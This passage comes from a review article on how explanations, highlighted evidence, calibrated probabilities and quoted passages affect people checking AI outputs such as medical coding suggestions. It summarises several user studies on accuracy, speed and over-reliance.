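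The study also had no condition that showed suggestions without highlights, and suggestions alone can save time. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that lists five to seven ICD codes for a note. The paper doesn't describe any highlighting. For notes averaging 307 words, the tool reduced the median coding time of 15 participants by 46%. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers extracted data from trial reports 27% faster when they started from a language model's answers, and their accuracy was 0.85 instead of 0.80.

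*MKE-Coder* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of evidence. Two novice and two intermediate coders worked on 100 Chinese medical records without help, with codes from another model, and with codes and supporting sentences from MKE-Coder. Novices were 6.7% more accurate and 26% faster with MKE-Coder's codes and sentences than with the other model's codes. Intermediate coders were 3.3% more accurate and 33% faster. But MKE-Coder's codes were also more often correct in the paper's own tests, so the sentences may account for only part of the improvement.

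Coders judged that 3.84% of MKE-Coder's evidence sets did not support the code at all, and that nearly half supported it only partly. They also said that seeing the evidence made them more tolerant of the system's mistakes. *MKE-Coder* presents this as an advantage, but it could be a problem for a hospital that relies on coders to reject wrong codes.

The largest test of highlighted words on medical text used lay people. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 online workers whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some workers saw no model prediction, some saw only the prediction, and some saw both the prediction and the words that had most influenced it. Three workers judged each sentence in each condition, and the researchers took the majority answer. The predictions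 came from two versions of a linear model, with accuracies of 70% and 89%.

Adding the influential words made the workers' majority judgment more likely to be correct. The benefit was clearest for sentences that workers had judged wrongly without any prediction. When the model was right about such a sentence, the majority was correct 88.9% of the time with the words and 76.4% without them. When the model was also wrong, the majority was correct 50% of the time with the words and 25% without them. This last comparison probably rests on only about 50 majority decisions, based on the published averages and correlations.

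Workers seem to have noticed when the highlighted words were a poor reason for the prediction. In some wrong predictions, "canal" or "left" was listed as a sign of an abnormality, which even a lay person can doubt. These explanations were revealing because a linear model computes its output directly from word weights, so the listed words had influenced the prediction. In a transformer's attention map, an odd word could also appear because the map misrepresents what influenced the prediction.

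The study does not show whether the highlighted words cause over-reliance, because Genc and colleagues did not report separate results for sentences that people judged correctly on their own and the model got wrong. They combined these with sentences that the model got right, and found no significant effect for the combined group. They also write that the words helped more when the model was confident, but their regression table shows a significant benefit only when its confidence was low.

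People may prefer highlighted text even when it doesn't improve their decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 physicians diagnose lung diseases with a conversational assistant that explained its advice with highlighted text, a table, a decision tree or a flowchart. The physicians preferred and trusted highlighted text most, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats. They were right in 97.5% of cases with a reliable assistant and 95.5% with a less reliable one, so no format could have improved their accuracy much. The study also didn't test the assistant without explanations.

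### LIME highlights and calibrated probabilities

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, about 80% of the labels with a probability of 0.80 should be correct. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether LIME highlights help people more than a calibrated probability alone. About 100 online workers per condition judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and other groups did the same with book reviews. They were shown labels from a RoBERTa classifier that was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, about as often as people working alone.

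Bansal and colleagues found that RoBERTa's raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, so they corrected them using separate data. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the classifier was right 84% of the time. People who saw its prediction and probability were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted label. Adding the highlights did not significantly change accuracy on beer reviews or book reviews.

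The averages combine opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlights for the predicted label made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with human-written explanations on law-school admission questions. On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see, so people may have learned to trust it less.

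They also tried to reduce over-reliance by highlighting words for the opposite label when the classifier was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain predictions less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Highlights chosen by a person were no better than LIME's, so more plausible highlights would probably not solve the problem.

The experiment also shows how a probability can help a reviewer decide which labels to check. Bansal and colleagues split each set of reviews at the median probability, about 0.89. The 25 less certain predictions included seven of the eight errors, so someone with time to reread only half the reviews could find most of the errors by rereading those. Highlights don't help with this choice, because every document has some, whether its label is right or wrong.

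A coder can't use a probability to find the relevant passage in a long summary, or to catch a wrong code that the model gave a high probability. Probabilities for rare ICD codes are also difficult to calibrate, because developers have few examples to check them against. Carvallo and colleagues do not report whether the probabilities they showed were calibrated, so their experts' high ratings show only that people like having a probability.

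Recent studies of language models found a similar pattern. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in a question that supported its answer. People took 47 seconds to check an answer with highlights and 62 without. Highlights made them more accurate at judging correct answers (84.5% against 78.8%) but less accurate at judging wrong ones (54.8%, hardly better than guessing). In *PageGuide* (2026), a browser tool that highlights evidence on web pages reduced the average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds, but made almost no difference for wrong answers (76 and 77 seconds).

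### Quoted passages

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether quoted passages help people check an AI system's answers. They asked 162 members of the public to check answers that the system had supposedly extracted from three science articles, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, the second had three passages from it, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

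The last two rows of the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates and the 30% share of wrong answers.

| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
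| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the written explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. They were just as confident in their judgments as the others. The researchers had asked the language model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. People with passages caught about twice as many errors but also rejected about one correct answer in six.

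The software found the passages by matching words in the answer with words in the article, so it did not need access to the model's workings. A hospital could similarly match the official descriptions of ICD codes with text in the patient's record, as Mullenbach and colleagues did in their comparison. If the passages for a pneumonia code never mention pneumonia, the coder has good reason to open the full record.

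Passages were less useful for answers that combined information from several parts of the article. For these, people were most accurate with the full text, although the difference between full text and passages was not statistically significant. Diagnoses that rest on scattered remarks may be hard to check for the same reason. One solution is to let readers decide how much evidence they need. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found that people checked claims more accurately, and read less, when they could go through ranked sentences one at a time instead of receiving a fixed selection. They usually read slightly more than the minimum needed to decide.

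*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that no single kind of support works best for every task. Medical coders could use probabilities to choose which codes to check and quoted passages to check them. *PageGuide* proposes a similar combination for web pages, with an error estimate for each step next to the highlighted evidence. It recommends testing whether people can still find mistakes in steps that the system marks as highly certain.
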